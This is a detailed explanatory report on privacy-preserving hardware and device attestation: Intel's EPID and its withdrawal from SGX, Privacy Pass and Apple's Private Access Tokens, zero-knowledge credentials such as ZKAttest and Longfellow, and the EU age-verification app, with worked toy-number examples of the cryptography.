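According to the white paper, one public key typically covered millions of private keys. If Intel had divided 2.5 billion keys into groups of 2.5 million, there would have been 1,000 groups. A town with 100,000 of these chips would then have had about 100 from each group, assuming they were evenly spread, compared with only about three phones from any one Android batch. EPID groups could be this large because each chip had its own key, so Intel did not have to distrust a whole group when one key leaked.

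For Software Guard Extensions (SGX), the best-documented use of EPID, Intel put machines in the same group if they had the same type of processor and the same security patches (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019, *OPERA*). Every attestation included the group number, which revealed both facts. Owners who had a rare processor or had put off an update could hide among fewer machines. Removing the group number would not have solved this, because the attestation also listed the processor's security version. Relying parties wanted that information, since an unpatched machine might not keep their secrets safe.

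### One check from start to finish

SGX lets a program run in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system cannot read. A company can therefore run a program on somebody else's computer without trusting its owner. Attestation lets the company verify that its program is running unaltered in a real enclave, not a simulated one.

A computer first had to obtain an EPID key for SGX. It sent Intel a permanent identifier, unique to that machine, and its patch level. Intel assigned it to a group, and the two carried out a joining procedure that gave the computer its private key. Each check then took six steps, which Chen, Zhang and Lai and the service's specification from Intel describe:

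1. The company, which Intel called the service provider, asked its enclave for proof.
2. The enclave passed up to 64 bytes of data, such as the hash of a message, to the quoting enclave, an Intel program on the same computer that held the EPID key.
3. The quoting enclave wrote a statement containing the group number, the security versions, a hash of the company's program, the identity of the program's signer and the 64 bytes. It signed the statement and encrypted the signature so that only Intel could read it.
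4. The service provider received the statement and forwarded it to Intel over a connection that identified the provider.
5. Intel decrypted and verified the signature, checked the patch level and returned a signed report with the date and time.
6. The service provider confirmed that the hash matched its own program. If the report described the machine as out of date, the provider decided whether to trust it anyway. It then sent its secrets to the enclave.

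The service provider was the relying party, and Intel was both issuer and checker. A privacy CA in Intel's position could have identified the machine at every check, but Intel saw the machine's identifier only when the machine joined. At each later check, Intel saw which company was asking, which program was running, who had signed that program, the 64 bytes of data and possibly the company's network address. It did not see which computer had produced the proof.

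Intel could therefore build a detailed record of service providers' activities. Chen, Zhang and Lai argued that companies handling sensitive data might hesitate to use the service because an intruder or a dishonest employee at Intel could read the record.

Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, went further and concluded that Intel's design destroyed signers' anonymity, because machines revealed a permanent identifier when they joined and only Intel could decrypt the signatures. Neither fact identifies a signer. DAA also reveals the chip when it joins, and decrypting an EPID signature gave Intel only an anonymous signature.

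Swami also advised assuming that Intel knew every machine's EPID key, and this point is harder to dismiss. When a computer joined, it uploaded an encrypted backup of its private key to Intel. The encryption depended on two secrets in the processor. Intel kept a copy of one and said it did not keep the other, but outsiders could not confirm how the second secret had been created.

### Linkable and unlinkable signatures

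Each service provider chose linkable or unlinkable signatures when it registered, and Intel's service rejected signatures of the other type. With linkable signatures, Intel's report included a pseudonym based on the service provider's name, as in DAA. Intel could also see the pseudonyms, so it could count one machine's visits to a provider without knowing which machine it was.

Swami claimed that SGX signatures were always linkable, because the name used to compute the pseudonym always began with the service provider's number. The claim conflicts with Intel's specification. A fixed beginning would not make signatures linkable if the rest of the name were random, because the pseudonym depends on the whole name.

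Brickell and Li recommended linkable signatures for opening accounts, because a thief could otherwise use one stolen key to open many accounts at the same institution. In their examples, Citibank could use one name permanently. Netflix could change its name daily and still stop two machines from using the same stolen key on the same day.

Intel's white paper described tracking as optional and requiring both parties to agree. But in the SGX service, the provider chose the setting, as the verifier does in DAA.

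### The CacheQuote attack

*CacheQuote* (Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, 2018) showed that Intel's implementation of EPID leaked information about a machine's private key. A dishonest attestation provider could use the leak to recover part of the key and then link all attestations from that machine. Only Intel could have done this, because it was the only attestation provider at the time. The attack also required control of the machine's operating system.

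The researchers' example was the messaging service Signal, which ran a program in SGX enclaves on its servers to find out which of a user's contacts also used Signal, without revealing the results to Signal's operators. Signal chose unlinkable signatures to hide the identity of those servers from Intel, and the attack would have removed that protection.

Dall and colleagues demonstrated the leak on a laptop and notified Intel in January 2018. The fault was in Intel's software, not in EPID's mathematics, but a security proof for the mathematics does not protect an owner against such a fault.

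### How Intel withdrew EPID

Intel chose EPID for SGX to protect users' privacy, according to its *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018). It ran the checking service itself because it had seen few services that let people use TPMs for general attestation. But large enterprises and service providers kept asking to run their own checks. In December 2018 Intel described components that let them do so, designed with its Xeon E server processors in mind.

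Intel then withdrew EPID in stages. It left EPID out of third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and all later ones, explaining that data-centre customers had moved to the alternative mainly because it gave them more control and relied less on Intel's infrastructure. On 2 April 2025 Intel closed the checking service, noting that many products that used it were no longer supported and that newer ones supported only the alternative. In March 2026 Intel removed the EPID code from its SGX software for Linux and stopped distributing the EPID quoting enclave.

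The closure also affected machines that still worked. Their quoting enclaves encrypted every signature so that only Intel could read it, and no other company could take over checking them. Dall and colleagues point out that Intel added this encryption, which the EPID protocol does not include.

### A certificate for every machine

The replacement uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), an ordinary signature scheme in which each public key matches one private key. Each processor or multi-processor machine has its own signing key, for which Intel issues a certificate. An Intel program on the machine uses this key to certify a second key, which signs the attestations. The company running the checks gets certificates, revocation lists and patch information from Intel, and can then verify attestations without sending them to Intel.

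| | EPID through Intel's service | ECDSA with a certificate per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the signature | Intel | The data centre or another company |
| What Intel learns from a check | The service provider, the program and the time | Nothing, if another company verifies it |
| What relying parties can link | Nothing, or one machine's visits to the same provider | All proofs that carry the same machine's certificate |
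| Who controls access to the machine's permanent identifier | Intel | The machine's owner |

The certificate reduces the anonymity set from millions of machines to one for any relying party that receives it. A data centre could keep the certificates private and give outsiders only the result of each check, but it would then be an intermediary that could identify every machine.

Owners lost anonymity under the new system but gained control over their machines, as the last row of the table shows. Intel had restricted which enclaves could read a machine's permanent identifier, partly to prevent abuse where privacy mattered. Under the new system, the owner decides which enclaves may read it.

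### Why data centres did not need anonymity

Some customers did not want anonymous machines. Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* lists the need to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted" as one reason to choose ECDSA. A cloud company owns its servers and may well need to know which one has failed a check. Anjuna, which sells security software for enclaves, says it used ordinary certificates for most of its customers' needs and avoided EPID when customers did not require anonymity.

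These buyers differed from the people EPID could protect most. A home user streaming a film might well want to stop the film service from recognising the PC, but Intel mentioned only data-centre customers and the companies around them when it explained why it was dropping EPID. Intel's service was free, so its withdrawal doesn't show whether anybody would pay for anonymity. EPID's history shows that a manufacturer can put anonymous attestation into ordinary processors on a very large scale, and that its largest customers may give it no commercial reason to continue.

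Relying less on Intel did not in itself require giving up anonymity. Anyone with the group's public key can verify an EPID signature, and Intel offered software for companies to build their own verifiers. For SGX, Chen, Zhang and Lai built OPERA, a system that kept EPID signatures but let service providers verify them directly. OPERA still contacted Intel periodically, for example once a day, to confirm that its own enclaves were running on genuine, up-to-date hardware, but Intel no longer learned which programs the providers were checking or when.

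## How do Privacy Pass and Private Access Tokens separate the check from its use?

DAA and EPID depend on a special key inside the chip, so the manufacturer has to build in the anonymity and keep supporting it. Privacy Pass works with ordinary hardware. A company checks a device by any method it likes, even one that identifies the owner, and the device then receives tokens, which are short signed messages that each work once. The device later presents a token to a website, which can confirm that the token is genuine, but nobody can tell from the token which check led to it.

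The first users of Privacy Pass were people on Tor, a network that hides users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through several computers. Because many Tor users reach the web through the same few addresses and some send spam or attacks, websites kept asking all of them to solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles for telling people from automated programs. In 2018 Alex Davidson, Ian Goldberg and colleagues published *Privacy Pass: Bypassing Internet Challenges Anonymously*. According to Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, the aim was to spare Tor users some of the CAPTCHAs from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for millions of websites. Solving one CAPTCHA gave a user tokens to redeem for skipping later ones.

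### Signing a token without seeing it

The issuer makes a blind signature, a method that David Chaum invented for untraceable digital payments. Denis, Jacobs and Wood (2023), in *RSA Blind Signatures*, specify the version that Apple's tokens use. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, modulo n, gives back the original number. The device wants a signature on m, a padded hash of the token's contents:

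1. **Blind:** the device picks a random number r and sends z = m · rᵉ mod n.
2. **Sign:** the issuer returns t = zᵈ mod n.
3. **Unblind:** the device computes s = t · r⁻¹ mod n, which amounts to dividing by r.
4. **Verify:** anyone can confirm that sᵉ mod n equals m.

The method works because zᵈ equals mᵈ · r. Dividing by r leaves mᵈ, an ordinary RSA signature on m.

As a small example, let n = 3233 (53 × 61), e = 17 and d = 2753. The powers 17 and 2753 undo each other because their product, 46,801, is one more than a multiple of 52 × 60. Suppose m is 2790 and the device picks r = 7.

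| Step | Calculation (mod 3233) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 7¹⁷ = 2369, then 2790 × 2369 | 1258 |
| Sign | 1258²⁷⁵³ | 455 |
| Unblind | 455 ÷ 7 | 65 |
| Verify | 65¹⁷ | 2790 |

Here 455 happens to divide evenly by 7. In general, the device multiplies by the inverse of r. The inverse here is 462, because 7 × 462 = 3234, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3233.

The issuer saw only 1258 and 455, so it cannot recognise the token with m = 2790 and signature 65 if that token turns up later. A different token, with m = 3086 and signature 5, would have produced the same exchange if the device had picked r = 91. Every valid token fits every exchange for some value of r, so nothing in the issuer's records makes one match more likely than another.

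More computing power would not help the issuer unblind tokens. Davidson and colleagues require every Privacy Pass protocol to preserve this secrecy even if someone solves the mathematical problems that its signatures rely on. A future quantum computer could forge RSA tokens, but it could not unblind old ones. Denis and colleagues warn that a dishonest issuer could publish a malformed key and learn something about a message it can guess. The device puts 32 random bytes in each token, which makes guessing infeasible.

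Websites also need assurance that a device cannot make its own tokens. Denis and colleagues cite a proof by Anna Lysyanskaya that, under an assumption about the difficulty of RSA, a device with 100 signatures cannot turn them into 101.

### Tokens that only the issuer can verify

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols*, by Celi, Davidson and colleagues, standardises two types of token. One uses blind RSA signatures, and the other uses an elliptic curve and a number k that only the issuer knows. For the second type, the device turns the token's contents into a point P on the curve, picks a random number r and sends r·P to the issuer. The issuer multiplies this by k and sends the result back. The device removes r, which leaves k·P, and hashes that point to make the last part of the token. To verify the token, the issuer computes k·P again from the contents, hashes it and compares the result with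 the last part of the token.

The issuer must also prove that it used the secret key k that matches its public key, so that it cannot single out one device by using a different key for it.

These tokens suit a company that both issues and accepts them. The part that proves a token genuine is 48 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA. IETF's *Batched Tokens* (2024) describes how an issuer could also produce many tokens at once, with one proof shared among them. But an independent website could verify them only by asking the issuer or by holding k itself, and anyone who holds k can forge tokens. With RSA tokens, a website needs only the issuer's public key, so it can verify them without the issuer's permission or knowledge.

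### Who checks, who issues and who accepts

Davidson and colleagues divide the work among four roles: the device, the checker, the issuer and the website. The website decides which issuer to trust, and the issuer decides which checkers to trust. The standard doesn't specify what the check must be. As the blog Educated Guesswork points out, a checker can in principle demand anything, such as a solved CAPTCHA or an attestation from secure hardware.

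One company may fill several roles, and the precautions depend on which ones it combines:

- **One company does everything.** Cloudflare began this way. The check must not identify the user, and the device should either wait before spending a token or hide its network address. Otherwise the company could match the two events by time or address.
- **One company checks and issues, and others run the websites.** The device needs the same precautions, and the issuer must not learn which site a token is for.
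- **One company issues tokens and runs the websites, and another does the checking.** The check may identify the user, for example through an account, because the checker doesn't see where the user spends the token.
- **Three separate companies.** The check may identify the user here too.

When the checker is separate from the issuer, the issuer must serve more than one website, because otherwise the checker could infer the site from the issuer's name. Davidson and colleagues assume that separately run companies do not collude, and leave enforcement to others.

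### From a website's challenge to a token

Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022 with iOS 16 and macOS Ventura. Pauly (2022), in *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens*, demonstrated them for Apple by logging in to the *Financial Times* on two iPhones. The phone with the older system had to get past a CAPTCHA, while the newer one went straight in. Pauly's talk and Apple's *Challenge* (2022), a guide for developers, describe what happens in between:

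1. The website answers the phone's request with a challenge. This contains the token type, the issuer's name, the website's own name and, if the site wishes, 32 random bytes. The site also sends the issuer's public key.
2. The phone combines a hash of the challenge with 32 random bytes of its own, and blinds the result.
3. The phone sends the blinded request to Apple, which checks the device using certificates in its Secure Enclave and confirms that the owner's Apple account is in good standing. Apple can also limit how often a device gets tokens, to catch phones that somebody is running as a farm.
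4. Apple forwards the request to the issuer that the site named. Cloudflare and Fastly, which both deliver web pages on behalf of other companies, were the first two. The issuer trusts Apple, so it signs without knowing anything about the phone.
5. The phone unblinds the signature and sends the finished token to the website.
6. The website verifies the token with the issuer's public key and makes sure that nobody has spent it before.

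The old privacy CA would have kept a list of which device received which certificate. Apple cannot compile such a list from these requests, because it sees them only in blinded form.

If the site includes random bytes in its challenge, the phone has to get the token during the visit. Otherwise, the phone can collect tokens beforehand and use them later.

### What the website learns

The only thing the website learns from the token is whether it is valid. IETF's *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026) describes this as a single bit of information, although it also proposes tokens that carry more. A basic RSA token is 354 bytes long and consists of the token type, the phone's random bytes, a hash of the site's challenge, a hash of the issuer's key, and the signature. None of these comes from the phone's hardware or the owner's account.

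A valid token therefore means that some device passed a check that the issuer accepts. If the issuer trusts several checkers, the token doesn't reveal which one checked the device. It also doesn't reveal the phone's model, software version or Apple account, or whether the same phone visited yesterday. The site still sees the visitor's network address, browser details and any cookies, and it can still recognize a visitor who logs in.

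The site also doesn't learn whether a person is present. Apple checks the device and the account, so an automated program on a genuine iPhone might well pass. According to *Clear Human Web* (2026), no Privacy Pass issuer attests to a person. *Private Access Tokens*, in which Tatoris and Guerreiro announced Cloudflare's support, nonetheless promised that visitors could prove they were human.

The table shows who knows what when a phone uses one of Apple's tokens.

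| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it | Whom it must not collude with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, as checker | Which device and account wanted a token, when, and from which issuer | Which website the token is for | The website, or an issuer that also runs it |
| Issuer | That Apple approved a device, and when | The device and account, and also the website if another company runs it | Apple, if the issuer also runs the website |
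| Website | That the token is valid, along with the visitor's network address and browser details | The device and the Apple account | Apple |

Cloudflare issues tokens and also receives them on behalf of its customers' websites, so the process often involves two companies, not three. Apple knows the device and Cloudflare knows the site. The issuer's name could also give Apple a clue about the site, which is why Pauly said each issuer should serve at least hundreds of servers.

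It is less clear whether Apple sees the visitor's network address. Tatoris and Guerreiro wrote that it does not, whereas Davidson and colleagues list addresses among what a checker may see. This matters if the companies pool their records. They still could not match a token to a blinded request, but they could compare times. Suppose an issuer signs 600 requests a second and a phone takes half a second to get its token. Apple and the website could then narrow a visitor down to about 300 phones, and a matching network address would usually leave one. *STAR* (2026), which surveys ways of limiting anonymous users, also names timing as Privacy Pass's weakness under collusion.

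Mozilla states more broadly that the source of the check and the issuer could track users if they colluded. This would require the issuer to be able to tell which site each token is for. Cloudflare knows this when it handles the site's traffic. An issuer would also know it under a rate-limited version of the protocol, but that draft has expired. An issuer that provides basic tokens and has no connection with the website could add little to what Apple already knows.

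### Collecting and reselling tokens

A token contains nothing about the device that obtained it, so another device can spend it. Davidson and colleagues call the resulting abuse a hoarding attack, in which many devices collect tokens and pass them to a single device, which spends them at a website that was trying to limit each visitor.

Buyers for tokens probably exist, because attackers already pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) reports stable prices of $1 to $4 per thousand solved. On the forum for Apple's *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens*, a developer who tested iOS 16 in 2022 wrote that the phone seemed to answer only one challenge a minute. At that rate, one phone could produce 1,440 tokens a day, worth $1.44 to $5.76 at CAPTCHA prices. A used phone bought for $200 would pay for itself in one to five months if Apple didn't notice. The risk of resale therefore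 depends heavily on how many tokens Apple allows each device.

A website can make stockpiled tokens useless by putting fresh random bytes in every challenge. A buyer would then need a phone that answers while the site waits, much as CAPTCHA farms pass puzzles to workers in real time. But fetching a token during the visit exposes the phone's owner to the timing comparison more than collecting it in advance does.

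A company that both issues and accepts tokens can look for suspicious patterns. If it issues tokens to devices in many countries and most come back from a single data centre, somebody is probably pooling them. But the blind signature prevents the company from learning which phones supplied the tokens. Newer rate-limited credentials try to limit each device's use without identifying it.

### Where people use the tokens now

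Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) reports that its systems handle billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for privacy relays rather than CAPTCHAs. These relays hide users' network addresses from the websites they visit. Apple's Private Relay is one such service, and Chrome uses tokens for a similar feature. Apple also uses them for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone, and the search company Kagi uses them for private searches.

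All these services must limit access to people entitled to use them, but their operators don't want to know who made which request. Mozilla attributes their success partly to the small number of companies involved, which agree in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them. A relay can also reasonably require a subscription, whereas a public website that required a certified phone would shut out people who had no reason to expect a check.

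### Mozilla's objection and the case for the tokens

In June 2026 Mozilla credited Apple's design with preventing websites from linking a user's visits and with showing that limits on tokens are an effective tool for websites. But it objected that the check only means something if the manufacturer has overall control of the device, so anyone who presents a token also shows that they accept Apple's rules about software. If many websites came to rely on such tokens, access to the web would depend on owning expensive hardware from a few companies.

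Apple's case for tokens rests on the problems with the alternatives. Pauly argued that CAPTCHAs slow people down and shut out some users with disabilities or language barriers, and that websites often track visitors by network address to decide who gets an easy CAPTCHA. Tatoris and Guerreiro added that sites which cannot use CAPTCHAs tend to collect details of the visitor's device instead. Apple already has the information needed to recognise a genuine iPhone, so with tokens nobody else has to gather it.

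Apple also told developers to treat the tokens as optional and to let in visitors who don't have them. That answers part of Mozilla's objection, but the protocol cannot enforce this advice. The usual fallback for people without a token is a CAPTCHA, and Mozilla reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do. This gives websites less reason to keep offering the fallback.

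The Privacy Pass standard suggests that issuers accept several kinds of check so that people without certified hardware can get tokens too. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a website then cannot tell which check a visitor passed, so a token gives no more assurance than the easiest check. Mozilla argues that opening up Apple's design in this way would weaken privacy, because anyone could act as checker or issuer and users would have no good reason to trust them all not to collude. Davidson and colleagues also concede that keeping the number of checkers and issuers small to protect privacy concentrates power in those that remain.

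Cloudflare still defends anonymous tokens, arguing that websites already block visitors and will otherwise demand accounts or more tracking. But in April 2026 it warned that a system that lets users prove things about themselves can turn into one that requires them to. Its proposed test was whether anyone, anywhere, could build their own device and browser, run any operating system and still reach the web. If attestation from particular manufacturers became the only workable signal, Cloudflare wrote, "we should stop." Two months later it announced that it was working with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify on Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a design in which visitors could rely on a paid subscription or an established account instead of a certified device.

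## Can zero-knowledge proofs show compliance and hide everything else?

A Privacy Pass token shows a website only that some device passed some check, and direct anonymous attestation needs a special kind of signature that few issuers offered. A general zero-knowledge proof avoids both limits. The device keeps an ordinary certificate with an ordinary signature, and proves to the website that the certificate is valid and satisfies a rule, such as requiring firmware version 12 or later. The website sees neither the certificate nor the signature, and the issuer doesn't have to change anything.

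### Why hiding the other fields is not enough

Digital identity documents already have a simpler way to withhold information. In mdoc, the standard format for driving licences on phones, the issuer hashes each fact about the owner together with a random number called a salt, then signs the list of hashes. To prove one fact, the owner reveals that fact and its salt, and the website recomputes the hash and looks for it on the signed list. The other facts stay hidden because nobody can guess their salts.

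But the website receives the signed list every time, and the issuer's signature on it is as distinctive as a serial number. Two websites can compare signatures, and the issuer can recognise one that it made. According to a European text on digital identity wallets, quoted in *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026), salted hashes cannot fully prevent the issuer from linking uses, and zero-knowledge proofs are the only viable remedy.

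A device can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove to a website that it has a certificate whose signature verifies under the issuer's key, that the certificate is still valid today, and that the rule holds. The proof reveals the issuer's key, the date and the rule, but nothing else about the certificate.

The rule can still identify the owner. Suppose a website demanded proof of 32 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of half of all devices. It could use the answers to tell about four billion devices apart, even if every proof was perfect. For this reason, Brave's *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* argues that outsiders must be able to audit the statement a user proves, to check that it doesn't indirectly identify anyone.

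### An ordinary signature gives away its key

Most phones and hardware login keys sign with ECDSA, the scheme that replaced EPID in Intel's processors. Omitting the certificate from the message would not make an ECDSA signature anonymous, because anyone can compute the public key from the signature. An example with the same small numbers as before shows how, using ordinary multiplication in place of elliptic curves. The chip's secret is 7 and its public key is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.

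1. To sign a message whose hash is 3, the chip picks a random number, say 4, and computes R = 2⁴ = 16.
2. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so the chip also takes the remainder of R after division by 11, which is r = 5.
3. It computes s = (3 + 5 · 7) ÷ 4, working modulo 11, and gets 4.
4. The verifier checks that Rˢ equals 2³ · 13⁵. Both sides leave 9.

An observer who has R, s and the message can recover the public key by running the last step backwards. Dividing 9 by 2³ gives 4, and 13 is the only power of 2 whose fifth power is 4, so 13 is the chip's public key. With real elliptic curves, the calculation leaves a few candidate keys instead of one, which is too few to protect the chip's identity.

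In 2021 Cloudflare proposed that visitors to a website could touch a hardware login key instead of solving a CAPTCHA. The shared batch key would have shown the website which company made the device and which batch it came from. Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram (2021), in *ZKAttest*, designed a way to hide this. Secure hardware usually allows nothing except ordinary signing, which rules out schemes that need to calculate with the private key in other ways. In *ZKAttest* the hardware signs as usual and the user's computer does the rest:

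1. The computer reveals R, which is new and random in every signature, but keeps s secret. Without s, nobody can run the calculation backwards.
2. It sends a commitment to the public key, a value that hides the key but binds the computer to it.
3. It proves that it knows an s for which the committed key passes the ECDSA check.
4. It proves that the committed key is on the website's list of trusted keys, without showing which one it is.

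If the list held 50 keys, each shared by 100,000 devices, a proof could have come from any of five million devices instead of 100,000. Long lists are practical because doubling the list adds only a fixed amount to the proof.

*ZKAttest* covers one signature and one list. It cannot prove a fact inside a certificate, such as an expiry date, because the issuer signs a hash of the certificate. The device would have to prove that it computed the hash correctly. Hash functions scramble individual bits, which takes many operations to express in the kind of algebra that *ZKAttest* uses.

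### How Longfellow proves a whole credential

Longfellow, a proof system designed by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat at Google, handles the signature and the hash together. Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat, in *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*, presented it as a way to check ages online that works with credentials people already hold. For the European Union's age credential, the European Commission's *Age Verification Profile* requires the proof to establish four things:

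- The credential has a signature that verifies under the issuer's public key.
- It contains the requested fact, such as being over 18, and the fact is true.
- The phone can sign the website's fresh random value with the key named in the credential.
- The credential is within its period of validity.

The proof therefore covers two ECDSA signatures, one by the issuer and one by the phone's secure hardware, as Frigo confirmed in a message quoted in Curran's *Re: Longfellow ZK (google-zk)*. The hardware signature stops anyone from using a copied credential without the matching key, and it also explains the choice of ECDSA. Some signatures, notably the BBS family, were designed specifically for anonymous credentials, but IETF (2026) slides on standardising Longfellow rule them out because credentials have to work with the secure hardware and older systems now in use.

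Longfellow first expresses the whole check as a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that gives the right result only for a valid credential. The website can't run the circuit because it doesn't have the credential, so the phone has to prove to it that every step was computed correctly. It does this mainly with the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about many values to a claim about one.

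As a small example, suppose the phone claims that 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The phone adds the two cases of y together, which leaves 5x + 3, and sends that. The website puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and checks that 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The website picks a random x, say 4, for which 5x + 3 is 23. The phone puts x = 4 into the original formula and sends what is left, 7y + 8. The website checks that 8 + 15 = 23.
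3. The website picks a random y, say 6, for which 7y + 8 is 50. It works out the original formula once, for x = 4 and y = 6, and gets 50.

If the true total were different, the phone would have to send a false line in the first step to make the sum equal 11. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so checking at a random x almost always exposes the false line when the range of numbers is very large. Each extra variable doubles the number of cases but adds only one round, so 20 rounds cover about a million cases.

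The lines the phone sends would reveal something about the credential, so Longfellow masks them by adding random numbers. The phone commits to the masks in advance, using hashes, and proves at the end that all the checks succeed once the masks are removed. It derives the website's random picks from a hash of the messages so far, as in a Schnorr signature, so it can send the whole proof at once.

Frigo and shelat (2024) reported in *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA* that proving one ECDSA signature takes 60 milliseconds. A proof for a complete mdoc credential takes about 1.2 seconds on a phone, depending on the credential's size. This delay hardly matters for an occasional age check, but it would be a nuisance if every page of a website required a new proof. The proof is also a few hundred kilobytes, roughly a thousand times the size of a basic Privacy Pass token.

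Longfellow relies on hashes and needs no secret set-up values that someone must destroy afterwards. The IETF slides describe introducing new elliptic-curve cryptography in 2026 as irresponsible because of quantum computers, and present a hash-based system as the alternative. A quantum computer could still forge the underlying ECDSA signatures, so using hashes protects the proof but not the credential.

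Somebody also has to make sure that the circuit checks the right thing, since a faulty one might accept a child as an adult. The website therefore compares the circuit's hash with a list of approved hashes. Google's *Longfellow ZK System spec parameters* warns that the settings used by Google Wallet change relatively often as new circuits come out. Because the website can see which circuit the phone used, an owner who puts off updates may stand out slightly.

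### Proving a property of software instead of its fingerprint

A relying party wants to know whether a program has some property, such as containing no known security hole. It rarely needs the program's exact version, which the hash in an ordinary attestation reveals. Sadeghi and Stüble made this argument in 2004 and proposed property-based attestation, in which the device proves the property without revealing the hash.

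*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes two earlier ways to do this. In a 2006 protocol, a trusted certifier inspects the acceptable configurations and vouches for them. A 2008 version needs no certifier. The parties agree on a published list of acceptable configurations, and the device proves that its own is on the list without revealing which one.

If such a list held 40 versions of a phone's firmware, the proof would not reveal that an owner was three updates behind. If it held only one version, the proof would identify the software as exactly as the hash does. In both cases, an owner who had compiled a secure system at home would fail because it wouldn't be on the list. Imamura points out that the 2008 protocol removes the certifier only from the exchange of messages. Someone still has to inspect each configuration before it goes on the list.

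In principle, a device could prove the property directly by running the inspection inside a zero-knowledge proof. Imamura considers this impractical because the resources needed for a general proof grow with the complexity of the computation. Longfellow's circuit checks two signatures and some hashes, while inspecting software can mean compiling a whole program, feeding it random inputs for days, or having an AI model read the code.

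Imamura proposes doing that work in protected hardware instead, for software whose maker wants to keep the code secret:

1. The developer gives the secret source code to a builder, a public program running in an enclave or similar protected area. The builder compiles the code and issues a signed statement that links the hash of the source to the hash of the finished program.
2. The developer gives the same source to an auditor, another public program in protected hardware. It runs the tests and issues a signed statement that links the source hash to the results.
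3. The device attests the hash of the program it is running in the usual way.
4. The relying party checks that the program hash matches the builder's statement, and that the builder's and auditor's statements name the same source hash and build settings.

The relying party learns that the running program came from code that passed the audit, without seeing the code. This protects the developer's secrets but gives the device's owner no anonymity, because the relying party still receives the hash of the running program. Hiding the owner would require another layer, such as an anonymous signature on the attestation.

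| Method | What the relying party learns about the software | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attestation | The exact program | Whoever supplies the list of known hashes |
| Property certificate | That a certifier vouched for it | The certifier |
| Proof of being on a list | That it is one of the listed programs | Whoever writes the list |
| Imamura's audit | Its hash, the audit settings and the results | Whoever chooses the required audits |

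Auditing in protected hardware takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof of the same work. According to Imamura, the hardware slows a program by a constant factor because of tasks such as encrypting memory, and attestation adds further overhead. Existing tools run almost unchanged. In Imamura's prototype, an SGX enclave ran a syntax check and Bandit, a scanner for security flaws, on a Python script and produced a signed statement of the results. This test was much simpler than auditing a phone's operating system.

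If someone finds a flaw in the protected hardware, its maker withdraws trust from the affected version, and developers have to repeat their builds and audits on repaired machines. If the rebuilt program has a different hash, they also have to reinstall it on every device. The scheme depends on the hardware keeping its keys secret, and Imamura cites an attack, TEE.fail, that extracted such keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, run the machines.

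A developer could also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so relying parties should specify the audits they require. This gives them the power to decide what counts as good software. A rule about properties allows the owner a wider range of software than a rule about exact versions, but the owner does not write the rule in either case.

### A zero-knowledge proof and a device check in one app

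The European Union's age verification app combines a zero-knowledge proof with a device check. It proves a fact about a person, but involves the same parties and risks as a proof about a processor. The European Commission publishes the specification and a sample app, and countries build their own versions. The Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint* (2026) lists France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland as running pilots during 2026. In November the Commission added instructions for testing with the Danish and French versions.

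The European Commission's *Threat Model* and the European Commission's *How It Works* describe the process:

1. The user proves their age to an issuer, for example with a national electronic identity, a passport and a selfie, or a visit to a post office.
2. The issuer checks that the request comes from a genuine copy of an approved app. The recommended evidence is a signed statement from the app's provider, which is valid for less than 24 hours.
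3. The issuer sends the phone a batch of signed proofs of age. The recommended batch holds 30, valid for at most three months.
4. A website asks for proof of age and sends a fresh random value. The user approves the request with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan.
5. If the phone supports it, the app makes a zero-knowledge proof from its credential. If not, it sends one of the 30 signed proofs as it is and then deletes it.
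6. The website checks the answer using a list of approved issuers that it downloaded earlier. It doesn't contact the issuer.

The device check happens in step 2, before the user visits any website. The website never receives the attestation, so it learns nothing about the phone from the check. Privacy Pass separates the check from the use of its result in much the same way.

The 30 items in a batch are ordinary signed credentials, not zero-knowledge proofs. The app uses each one only once because two websites that received the same signature could match it. A phone that makes zero-knowledge proofs doesn't need single-use credentials, because it makes a new proof each time.

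An adult could load a child's phone with proofs of age. The Commission counts the finite, single-use batch as one limit on this abuse, but the rule that the app deletes a proof after showing it applies to the plain method. If a phone can make any number of zero-knowledge proofs from one credential, only the three-month expiry and the issuer's limits on new batches restrain the abuse.

### What the threat model says about tracking and collusion

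The Commission examines tracking between websites separately from collusion between an issuer and a website. It considers the remaining risk low in both cases, but the two methods of proof give very different protection.

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Plain signed proof |
|---|---|---|
| Two websites compare what they received | They find no match | They find no match if the app never reuses a proof |
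| The issuer and a website compare records | They find no match | They can identify the user if the issuer kept copies or hashes |
| The website learns which issuer signed, and so usually the user's country | The Commission says this method reduces the exposure | Yes |

A single faulty field could undo the plain method's protection. The example credential in the Commission's older profile records the signing time to the second. If all 30 proofs in a batch had the same distinctive time, two websites could match them without comparing signatures. The current threat model requires issuers to normalise these times so they cannot serve as a fingerprint.

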